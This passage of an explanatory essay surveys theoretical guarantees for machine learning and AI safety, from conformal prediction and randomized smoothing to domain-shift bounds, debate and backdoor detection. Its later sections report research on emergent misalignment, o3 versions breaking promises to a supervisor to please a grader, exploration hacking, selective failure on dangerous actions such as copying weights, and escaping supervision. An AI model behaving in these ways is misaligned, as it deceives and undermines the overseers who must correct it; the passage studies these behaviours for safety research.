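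Suppose a hospital has a model that gives a probability to each possible diagnosis. For each new patient, the hospital wants a set of diagnoses that misses the true one at most 10 per cent of the time. It takes 999 patients with known diagnoses whose data were not used in training. It scores each patient as one minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The hospital sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest as its cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the set for each new patient contains every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15 per cent.

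The proof ranks the new patient's unknown score together with the other 999. If the new patient comes from the same population as the others, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case it is no higher than the cut-off and the true diagnosis is on the list. Ties can only make this more likely. In general, with n calibration examples and an error target of α, the cut-off is the score ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

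The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as making no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. The data assumption is slightly weaker than i.i.d., because the order of the examples has to be irrelevant but they don't have to be independent. A bad model gets the same guarantee as a good one, but its lists are longer. If the model's probabilities were random, a typical list would include about 90 per cent of all possible diagnoses, which would be no use to a doctor.

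The 90 per cent is an average over patients. If 80 per cent of patients have common illnesses and the list is right for 97 per cent of them, it can be right for only 62 per cent of the rest and still meet the target. A patient with a rare disease might reasonably want a guarantee for people like her. The hospital can provide one by calibrating separately on each group it can identify in advance, but it needs enough examples from each.

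A guarantee for every individual case is impossible in general. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits several groups of statisticians with the proofs. With continuous measurements, such as blood pressure and temperature, no calibration patient exactly matches the new one. Without further assumptions, the data cannot show how often the model is wrong for patients with exactly those measurements, and any list long enough to be safe would be too long to be useful.

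The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. An unlucky choice of 999 patients gives a cut-off that is too low, though coverage will usually be between 88 and 92 per cent.

Conformal prediction needs only some labelled examples and a sorting step, with no retraining. *The Washington Post* used a version of it on election night in 2020 to put ranges around its estimates of the votes still to be counted. The method's guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and the new cases are exchangeable. That could have held only approximately on election night, because counties that report early aren't a random sample of all counties. This problem is common because people most want a guarantee when new cases may differ from earlier ones.

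### Randomized smoothing

An attacker can often make an image classifier give a different answer by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences, but stronger attacks later broke most of them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size.

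Their method makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier gives the most common answer on a share p of noisy copies, no change smaller than

σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the final answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell curve reaches before a share p of it lies below. For p = 0.99 that is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is about 1.16. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares. A radius of 1 therefore lets an attacker turn one pixel from black to white, or change a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

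The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the image, with, say, 99 per cent of them on the correct side of the classifier's boundary. Altering the image moves the cloud, and an attack succeeds once half of it has crossed the boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that, of all boundaries that cut off the same share of the cloud, a flat one lets the attacker succeed with the smallest move. A flat boundary that cuts off 1 per cent lies 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, so the attacker has to move the cloud at least that far. The proof makes no assumption about the classifier, and no method that uses only these shares can guarantee a larger radius.

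Smoothing lowers accuracy, and certification takes much more computation. On ImageNet, an ordinary network of the same design gets about 76 per cent of images right. With σ at 0.25, the smoothed version got 67 per cent right, and only 49 per cent were both right and certified against changes of size 0.5. The best corresponding figures were 57 and 37 per cent for changes of size 1, and 44 and 12 per cent for size 3. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, while an answer without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

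Better models have since raised certified accuracy, making the same theorem more useful. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71 per cent for changes of size 0.5 by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classifying.

Even so, there's little sign that anyone uses randomized smoothing in a product. One reason is that its guarantee covers only small changes to the input. A standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 colour values, and if an attacker changes all of them equally, a radius of 1 allows less than one brightness level each. Real attackers can also put a sticker on a road sign or photograph it from an odd angle, and the theorem doesn't cover those changes unless they fall within the radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also notes a line of negative results about the method.

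### Treating the network as a black box

All three guarantees concern a narrow property that someone has written as a formula. Engineers enforce it by adding noise to the gradients, setting a cut-off on the scores, or taking a vote across noisy copies of the input. They don't need to know what the network has learned. They don't need to know this for the held-out test bound either, which is probably the guarantee they rely on most. The generalization bounds for compressed language models do depend on what training produced, but hardly anyone relies on them.

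Some guarantees are exceptions to the black-box pattern, because they come from verification methods that examine every unit in a network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used one of these methods on prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They proved, for example, that a network would advise a sharp right turn if another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. To prove this, they didn't need to explain why deep networks generalize. But each network had only 300 hidden units. According to Cohen and colleagues, by 2019 nobody had shown that exact methods of this kind could handle networks with more than about 100,000 units, and at that size they worked only if engineers trained the network in a way that limited what it could learn. Looser methods scaled further, but not to networks that could handle ImageNet.

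Differential privacy is only partly an exception. It changes how the network learns, so it can't protect a model that has already been trained without it, but its privacy proof holds for any gradients.

Deep learning science helps developers get guarantees without giving up as much model quality. Sinha and colleagues fitted scaling laws for private training to choose VaultGemma's size, batch size and number of steps, and the laws predicted its final loss to within 1 per cent. If the laws had been wrong, the model would have been worse but just as private. This is a modest argument for funding such research on safety grounds, since few companies will adopt a guarantee that ruins the model.

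It is harder to say whether anyone can define the worst harms from advanced AI as precisely as these properties. A sequence either was or was not in the training data, but whether an answer manipulates the reader depends on the reader, on what the system knows and on what happens next. Proofs about AI debate, in which two systems argue in front of a judge, are one attempt to get honest answers without defining every harm in advance.

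### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious attempt to extend guarantees to AI's effects on the world comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that AI systems in critical roles should meet standards like those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that testing alone can't show this, because testers may miss the input that causes a disaster. Their proposal has three parts:

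- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which says mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The proposal leaves open how developers build the AI, which can stay a black box if the verifier checks each output before anyone acts on it. Dalrymple and colleagues see a possible role for learning theory, because a rigorous account of how deep networks generalize might let engineers extrapolate from limited tests to a wider range of conditions. But they think such extrapolation would still depend on the tests resembling real use, and a deceptive system might behave well only when it detects a test. They therefore expect stronger guarantees to need a world model.

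A proof of this kind is only as reliable as its world model. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of n steps that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a thousand-step plan is guaranteed only a 37 per cent chance of being safe. Raising that to 99 per cent requires an error rate of about one in 100,000, and it isn't obvious how anyone would measure a rate that low for a model of human society.

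Dalrymple and colleagues list several specifications that should be manageable, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain pathogens. They concede that it is much harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. A specification could forbid advice that the system believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read the system's beliefs. It could instead use a measurable stand-in for harm, but a system that optimizes hard may find actions that satisfy the stand-in and still hurt people.

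Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, accepts in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that formal verification is useful but thinks its advocates claim too much. His first objection is that even a small language model has billions of weights, far too many for current verification tools. This would rule out proofs about the network itself, but the proposal can work by checking the network's outputs instead. His second, more serious objection is that the world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. For example, nobody knows enough biology to prove that a stretch of DNA is safe for humans.

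*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that a world model can be vague as long as it errs on the side of caution. For example, one could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body, by checking every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. A check this cautious would also block some useful gene therapies. The answer is good in principle, but nobody can yet do that check reliably, and it covers infection by viruses but not other dangers, such as a gene for a toxin.

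The reply also narrows the claim to areas that science understands well, such as power grids and supply chains. It says the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified. The narrower claim leaves out the systems most people use and much of what worries people about advanced AI, such as manipulation. The co-author answers that safer infrastructure would still limit the damage a hostile person or AI system could do.

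Since then, the largest project to pursue the idea has moved further in that direction. That project is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at ARIA, a British government research funding agency. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he had cancelled a planned phase of machine learning research because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

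Ammann set out the programme's new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, after taking over the programme. It has moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that help AI systems write proofs and help people check them. The original plan aimed for an international consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers a timely agreement "less likely". The programme will start with cybersecurity and ends in late 2027.

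This choice has a good precedent in an earlier American military programme, where software with a proof of correctness withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers, even when it ran on a helicopter. Writing such proofs by hand took too much work for most software, but AI can now do much of that work.

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple describes the aim as keeping an unsafe AI system in a container, having it produce software along with a proof that the software meets its specification, and letting out only software whose proof passes a check. His leading example in 2025 was a firewall for the internet connections that control power grids and water systems. A proof that the firewall blocks every unauthorized connection would hold whether the attacker was a person or an AI system, but it wouldn't show that the AI that wrote the firewall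 was safe for other uses.

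## What can theory say about behaviour outside the training data?

Engineers can write down a firewall's one job, but a general-purpose AI system will meet situations that nobody included in its training, and these worry safety researchers most. Suppose a company trains a coding agent on ordinary tasks, tests it on 10,000 new ones and finds a generalization gap close to zero. If one task in a million gives the agent an opportunity to switch off its own monitoring, the test has a 99 per cent chance of including no such task. If the opportunity arises only after release, the i.i.d. assumption fails, and no test on data like the training data will reveal the problem.

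The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, explains in its research agenda on learning theory that infinitely many functions fit any training set, and that they can differ on any other input. In the worst case, training produces a model that behaves exactly like a safe one until it is deployed and then pursues harmful goals. With a useful theory, developers could predict which function training will produce, or at least put a bound on how badly it could behave.

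### A bound with a term nobody can measure

The best-known limit of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then has to work for somebody new. Call the old setting S and the new one T. For every model in a class of yes-or-no classifiers,

error on T ≤ error on S + ½d + λ

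Here ½d measures how much the rate at which two models disagree can differ between S and T, taking the largest difference for any pair of models in the class. λ is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that any single model in the class can achieve. If ½d is 5 percentage points, λ is 3 percentage points and the filter gets 2 per cent of the old mail wrong, then it gets at most 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 per cent of the new mail wrong.

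The proof compares the filter with a benchmark, the model that achieves λ. On new mail, the filter can be wrong only where the benchmark is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on new mail at most ½d more often than on old mail. On old mail, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. So the filter's error on new mail is at most its error on old mail, plus ½d, plus λ, which is the sum of the benchmark's errors on old and new mail.

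An engineer can estimate d without any labels, roughly by training a classifier to tell old messages from new ones and measuring its accuracy, but can't estimate λ that way. Suppose the new user receives the same mix of mail as everyone else, a fifth of it newsletters, but considers the newsletters spam, while the old users want them. The mix is the same, so d is zero. But any filter gets each newsletter wrong for either the old users or the new one, so λ is at least 20 points. A filter with a 2 per cent error on the old mail will get between 18 and 22 per cent of the new user's mail wrong, and the engineer couldn't tell this from the unlabelled messages.

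If she had labels from the new user, she could estimate λ, but she could also test the filter on them and wouldn't need the bound. Without labels, she has to assume that λ is small. So instead of assuming that this filter will work in the new setting, she assumes that some filter in the class would work in both, which is also unproved. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that without strong assumptions about how the settings are related, their bounds can only be relative to how well such a filter would do.

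Using a richer class of models doesn't solve the problem. A large network might well handle both settings, which would make λ small, but a rich class also contains pairs of models that agree on all the old data and disagree on the new, which makes d large. Suppose some model in the class can distinguish safety tests from real use without error, and outputs "yes" for real use and "no" for tests. It disagrees with a model that always outputs "no" on every real case and on no test, so ½d is 1 and the bound doesn't rule out any error rate. Estimating d from samples also adds an allowance for sampling error, which grows with the VC dimension. Even for a VC dimension of 10, with 10,000 unlabelled messages from each setting and 95 per cent confidence, the allowance is about 57 percentage points.

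### Methods built on the theory

The bound led to domain-adversarial training, a method introduced by Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues in 2015 that aims to make the measurable terms small. One part of the network turns each image into features, and a second predicts the label from them. A third part is trained to predict from the features whether the image came from the old setting or the new one. The first part is trained to produce features that make the second part's predictions more accurate and the third part's less accurate. If this works, the features of old and new images are hard to tell apart, so d is small.

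But this can make λ larger. Suppose half of the old mail is spam but only a tenth of the new mail is. If the features make old and new mail look alike, any filter that uses them will label the same share of each as spam. A filter that is perfect on the old mail will therefore label half of the new mail as spam and misclassify at least 40 per cent of the new mail. Han Zhao and colleagues, among others, showed in 2019 that forcing d down can increase the error on new data in this way.

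Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz proposed in 2019, aims to make a model rely on causal relationships rather than accidental ones. A network that has seen cows only on grass, for example, may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow. The hope is that causal relationships hold everywhere while accidental ones vary from place to place. IRM therefore trains on several settings, or "domains", and looks for features on which the same simple classifier is best in every domain.

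"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested IRM on handwritten digits coloured so that colour predicted the label better than shape did in the training domains. In the test domain, the link between colour and label was reversed. IRM got about 67 per cent of the test digits right, while ordinary training got about 17 per cent.

Two of the four inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, then ran the comparison that most reduced confidence in the field, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). They built a test suite called DomainBed from seven image collections, each divided into domains. One collection, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They compared plain training, which pools the data and minimizes the average error, with 13 specialized methods. Each method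 got 20 random choices of hyperparameters for each hidden domain, and they ran the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks in total.

The choice of hyperparameters mattered because a developer who faces a truly new setting has no data from it to tune on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing, the last of which cheats by looking at the hidden domain. The average accuracies, in per cent, included these:

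| Basis for choosing hyperparameters | Plain training | IRM | Domain-adversarial | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 66.6 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.2 | 62.0 | 63.4 | 65.0 |
| Images from the hidden domain | 68.7 | 66.9 | 67.7 | 69.2 |

CORAL, the best of the 13, matches the averages and correlations of the features across domains, an approach similar to domain-adversarial training. According to the paper's summary, no method beat plain training by more than one point, but in its results CORAL is 1.8 points ahead in the middle row. None of the gains was statistically significant. Switching from a small network to a larger one of the same type improved plain training by 3.7 points, more than any special method did.

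On the coloured digits, IRM had an advantage only with the cheating rule, with which it averaged 67.7 per cent accuracy across the three colour domains, against 57.8 for plain training. With tuning restricted to the training domains, the averages were 52.0 and 51.5. IRM helped when it was tuned with information from the new setting, which the bound also requires.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit their result to these collections and these networks. Most of the special methods have a setting that turns them into plain training, so similar scores aren't surprising. *ERM++* (2023) argues that even DomainBed's version of plain training was still too weak a baseline, because it left important choices untuned. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), however, reports a large gain for its own method on the reversed colours, where it scored 59.9 per cent, compared with 21.1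 for plain training and 21.5 for IRM. But this is a toy problem where everyone knows in advance which feature to ignore.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Jiang and colleagues tested whether generalization bounds could at least rank networks correctly on familiar kinds of data. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, asked the same question about new domains, using more than 12,000 networks trained by minimizing average training loss. They calculated the terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound for each network, then measured the rank correlation between those terms and the networks' actual error in a new domain. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ordering.

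One version of the full bound scored 0.496. Without λ, which an engineer wouldn't have, it scored 0.136. The network's error on fresh images from the old domains scored 0.712, so an ordinary held-out test predicted behaviour in the new domain better than the bound, which was designed for that purpose. The bound did badly mainly because d was large. The networks' features made it easy to tell images from the old and new domains apart, but many networks still classified the new ones well. The average uncertainty of the network's answers on unlabelled images from the new domain scored highest, at 0.734, although no theorem supports its use.

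Networks with nearly the same score on the old domains could score very differently on a new one. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem "underspecification" in 2020. They trained the same system many times, changing only details such as the random starting weights, and got models with almost identical test scores. But the models performed differently on stress tests, such as distorted photographs or eye scans from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

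They illustrated the idea with an epidemic model. Early in an epidemic, the growth rate of cases is the infection rate minus the recovery rate. Rates of 0.5 and 0.25 per day give the same early growth as rates of 0.35 and 0.1, so early case counts can't distinguish them. But in the standard model, about 15 per cent of people are infected at the peak with the first pair of rates, and 36 per cent with the second. More early case counts wouldn't help much. A modeller would need other information, such as how long people stay ill.

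Classical theory can't identify which of the equally good models will fail outside the training data, and D'Amour and colleagues recommended designing stress tests for the model's intended use.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In a stranger example from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not mentioning them. They then asked it open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

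*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts a control experiment that made the result harder to dismiss. The broad misalignment mostly disappeared when nearly identical insecure code appeared as material for a security course, so the model must have learned something from the apparent intent behind the code.

Other narrow datasets have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 26.8 per cent of replies from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, 34.5 per cent for risky financial advice and 27.3 per cent for dangerous sports advice, all on questions outside those subjects. Fine-tuning on any odd data may produce some of the effect. *Position* (2026), a sceptical paper, reports that models fine-tuned on strange but harmless tastes gave misaligned answers in 5.88 per cent of coherent replies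 for one dataset and 4.52 per cent for another, compared with the 4.01 per cent an earlier team had reported for malicious code. Studies that report low rates therefore need a control group, though a rate of 34.5 per cent is hard to explain this way.

Betley and colleagues suggested that the model had picked up a malicious persona, and experiments now support something like this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading and writing). These directions exist before any fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

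Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, disagree with the persona account. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be more harmful on nearer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that had only been told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. When the same training content was written as code instead of advice, the misalignment rate was about half as high on average. In one model, the direction associated with misalignment from bad medical advice had almost nothing in common with the one from insecure code.

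These accounts may be partly compatible, since a persona could change and distance could determine where the change shows. The behaviour vanishing when a direction is blocked is also stronger evidence about causes than a correlation. But a single persona shared by every misaligned model would be hard to reconcile with the mismatch between medical advice and code.

According to Li and colleagues, Betley's team found emergent misalignment by accident, rather than by testing a theory's prediction. Li and colleagues' own measure uses only the original model and the fine-tuning data, so a developer could calculate it before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it. This is real progress, but it has limits. The correlation of −0.73 comes from the layer of each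 model where the correlation was strongest, although many other layers showed the pattern too. And while Li and colleagues' measure can rank prompts by how badly the model will answer them once we know that the data cause misalignment, it doesn't show in advance that 6,000 examples of insecure code will cause it.

The idea that the effects of training fade with distance is much like the distance term, d, in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. But nobody could have used the theorem to choose the right distance, because in it the distance between a question about code and a question about the future of humanity depends on the class of models. The UK AI Security Institute complains that most explanations of how language models fail outside their training data are "post-hoc stories", and most work on emergent misalignment fits that description.

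### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model could score well by trying to do what its developers want or by trying to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model can't be told apart by their behaviour. This is another case of underspecification, with more at stake because the two behave differently when the grader is wrong or absent.

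*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only these preferences, not how any AI system behaved.

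Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, though it needed the tool to complete its task. The version from late in training broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. What the model had learned about the grader therefore changed the rate by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later.

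The team repeated the experiment with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against users, the leadership and an invented European law. Over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average. Their choices between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become better at following the documents. The method also picked out models that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one of these, the grader's influence on a style choice was 86 points, up from 33 before that training.

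All the evidence about how the tendency grows comes from one training run, and the tasks were mostly short. Fine-tuning on invented documents could also change a model in unintended ways. But the result casts doubt on the usual remedy of training on a wider range of examples. A model that correctly guesses what each new grader will reward will score well on the extra examples too, so they produce no errors for training to correct.

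People expected this, unlike emergent misalignment. Højmark and colleagues cite arguments from 2022 and 2023 that tracking the grader is a good strategy under almost any reward, so more reinforcement learning should make it more common. They tested that hypothesis, and their results supported it. But the arguments were informal and gave only the direction of the change, with no numbers, so OpenAI couldn't have used them to predict at what point in the run the tendency would become strong.

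Researchers have started to make the reasoning mathematical. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a toy model in which training can strengthen either explicit reasoning about reward or habits that earn reward without such reasoning. In this model, more varied training tasks make reasoning about reward more likely to dominate, even if it was very rare at the start. The model also predicts how much variety this takes. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Højmark and colleagues' experiment doesn't test these predictions, because it compared different stages of a single run rather than runs with more and less varied tasks.

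*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. Suppose that, during reinforcement learning, half of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and these earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.4. In the simplest version, training reweights the attempts in proportion to reward, so the share with such reasoning rises from 50 to 60 per cent in one step, even though nobody rewarded the reasoning itself. In a small simulation, the equation tracked the rise and fall of such traits very closely. A developer could use it to notice an unwanted trait spreading during training, but would have to keep measuring the correlation as training goes on. The equation also doesn't predict how a model with that trait will behave when there is no grader.

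## What has theory research aimed at safety delivered?

Most of the theory that safety researchers use was developed for other purposes. George Price, for example, devised his equation for evolutionary biology. In the past few years, several groups have begun to do theory specifically to make AI safer. They have proved some theorems and run some experiments on real models, but much of their work is still only planned.

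### Why training spreads some traits

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) takes the evolutionary approach further. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, present a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A developer who knew which pressure was making a harmful trait more common could remove that pressure instead of training against the symptoms.

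In the earlier example, attempts that involve reasoning about the grader earn a reward of 0.6 and the rest earn 0.4, so each training step multiplies the odds of such reasoning by 1.5. If the reasoning starts in 1 per cent of attempts, it appears in most of them after 12 steps, so being rare at the start gives little protection.

Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model trains for one step in each of ten environments, and each step multiplies the odds of any strategy that works there by 1.5. A strategy that works in all ten has its odds multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, compared with 1.5 for a habit that works in only one. The toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same prediction.

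The evidence so far is mostly about whether the Price equation's accounting works. The equation closely tracked the simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, where every run used the same reward rule and differed only in how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it was associated with good actions. Because the Price equation is close to an accounting identity, a good fit shows that the measurements are sound, but a developer still can't tell in advance which traits will earn more reward.

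The claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers also needs more evidence. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with the grader. vigji tried to repeat their experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, December 2026). This doesn't refute the original result, because the replication was one person's course project and Olmo 3 may have had much less reinforcement learning than o3. With a mature theory, researchers could have predicted which of the two models would show the effect.

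### Guarantees that allow a few failures

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a broader programme. In May 2025, its alignment team set out a plan to look for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a system will meet some specification if its training has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. The team thinks tests on current models may be too weak as evidence about much more capable ones, and full formal verification may be too hard. An asymptotic guarantee falls between the two, but the developer also needs separate evidence that real training gets close enough to the ideal.

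The team started with honesty, because people could ask an honest system whether a proposed action would cause harm. Its main example is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that honesty will be the best strategy because lies are harder to defend than the truth.

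Theorists found a serious problem with debate, called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can be sure that the argument contains an error but has only a one in a thousand chance of picking the step that contains it. In general, a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that would take an honest one impossibly long to refute.

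Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a possible remedy in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover can challenge an estimate, and the two systems then repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. It can give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, and if the steps are independent, the whole argument then has only a 37 per cent chance of being right.

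Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent, provided the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probability estimates don't change the verdict. The thousand-step argument isn't stable, because it would have a 90 per cent chance of being right if each step had a 99.99 per cent chance, and nobody can estimate probabilities that finely. An honest debater would have to find an argument that doesn't depend on such a long chain. UK AISI expects most real reasoning to have at least one unstable point, so this may often be impossible.

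The theorem is also only part of a case for safety. According to UK AISI, a developer who used debate would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers if the systems play it well enough.
3. The systems will behave similarly once people are using them.
4. It is safe enough for the systems to be right most of the time.

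The proof addresses only whether the game rewards correct answers. Training may not produce good players, because a model might deliberately avoid trying the behaviour that training would reinforce, which researchers call exploration hacking. According to UK AISI, learning theory can show that training will reach a nearly optimal strategy, but "only if everything is convex". The proof also doesn't address distribution shift, the problem of whether behaviour stays similar after release.

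Being right most of the time may not be enough for safety, even if everything else works. Guarantees from learning theory usually cover a share 1 − ε of cases, where ε is small. A system that meets its specification in 99.99 per cent of its actions can still fail 100 times in a million actions. Suppose that 100 of those million actions offer a chance to do serious damage, such as copying the model's weights to an outside server. If failures occur at random, the chance that any of them falls on a dangerous action is only about 1 per cent. But a capable model that could choose when to fail could fail on all 100 dangerous actions, behave perfectly the rest of the time, and still satisfy the guarantee.

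UK AISI acknowledges this weakness and suggests some ways round it. One is to combine many outputs, so that no single answer takes effect on its own. If three answers each have an independent one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, a majority vote is wrong about three times in 100 million. But a model that wrote all three could deliberately make the same mistake in each, and the vote would not catch it. The institute's learning-theory agenda also considers letting a model decline unsafe tasks, or checking candidate actions before they happen instead of correcting the model afterwards. Continued training after release would reduce distribution shift, but the bounds for it are on average regret, so a single disastrous error could still occur.

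The agenda has dozens of these unanswered research questions, many of them under a heading for questions on which the institute knows of no earlier work. For example, the institute asks whether anyone can bound how quickly a model forgets its safety training during later fine-tuning. It also asks for bounds that relate an attacker's power to the severity of the resulting failure, from a typo in a hospital discharge note to a hundredfold overdose. Another question is whether a PAC-Bayes or compression bound could cap the remaining chance that a prompt makes a model misbehave. Engineers had little use for the generalization bounds described earlier, but a held-out test couldn't easily replace them here, because attackers don't draw their prompts from the test distribution.

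The Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI launched in 2025, supports learning theory among other research areas. Its backers include governments, charities and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. Applications are now closed, and the institute says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Most of the projects have probably not produced their results yet, so it is too early to judge what the funding has achieved.

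### Estimating failures nobody has seen

A model that deliberately fails only on some inputs is much like a program with a secret trigger. In 2024 Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit Christiano founded, used classical learning theory to study such triggers. In their game, an attacker alters a model so that it misbehaves on one randomly chosen input and behaves as before on almost all other inputs. A defender is then given the altered model and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger.

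They proved that, with unlimited computing power, VC dimension essentially determines whether the defender can succeed. If the class of models has VC dimension d, the defender can succeed as long as the attacker changes the model on a share of inputs much smaller than 1/d. This links a 1970s measure of the richness of a model class unusually directly to a safety problem. But they also proved, under assumptions from cryptography, that no efficient defence exists when the attacker can use any program of reasonable size. Large networks may be closer to general programs than to a class with small VC dimension, so the negative result is probably more relevant to them.

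ARC's main project is to estimate how often a model will fail without waiting for it to fail. This matters because, as UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* explains, a system trying to escape supervision might misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably miss it.

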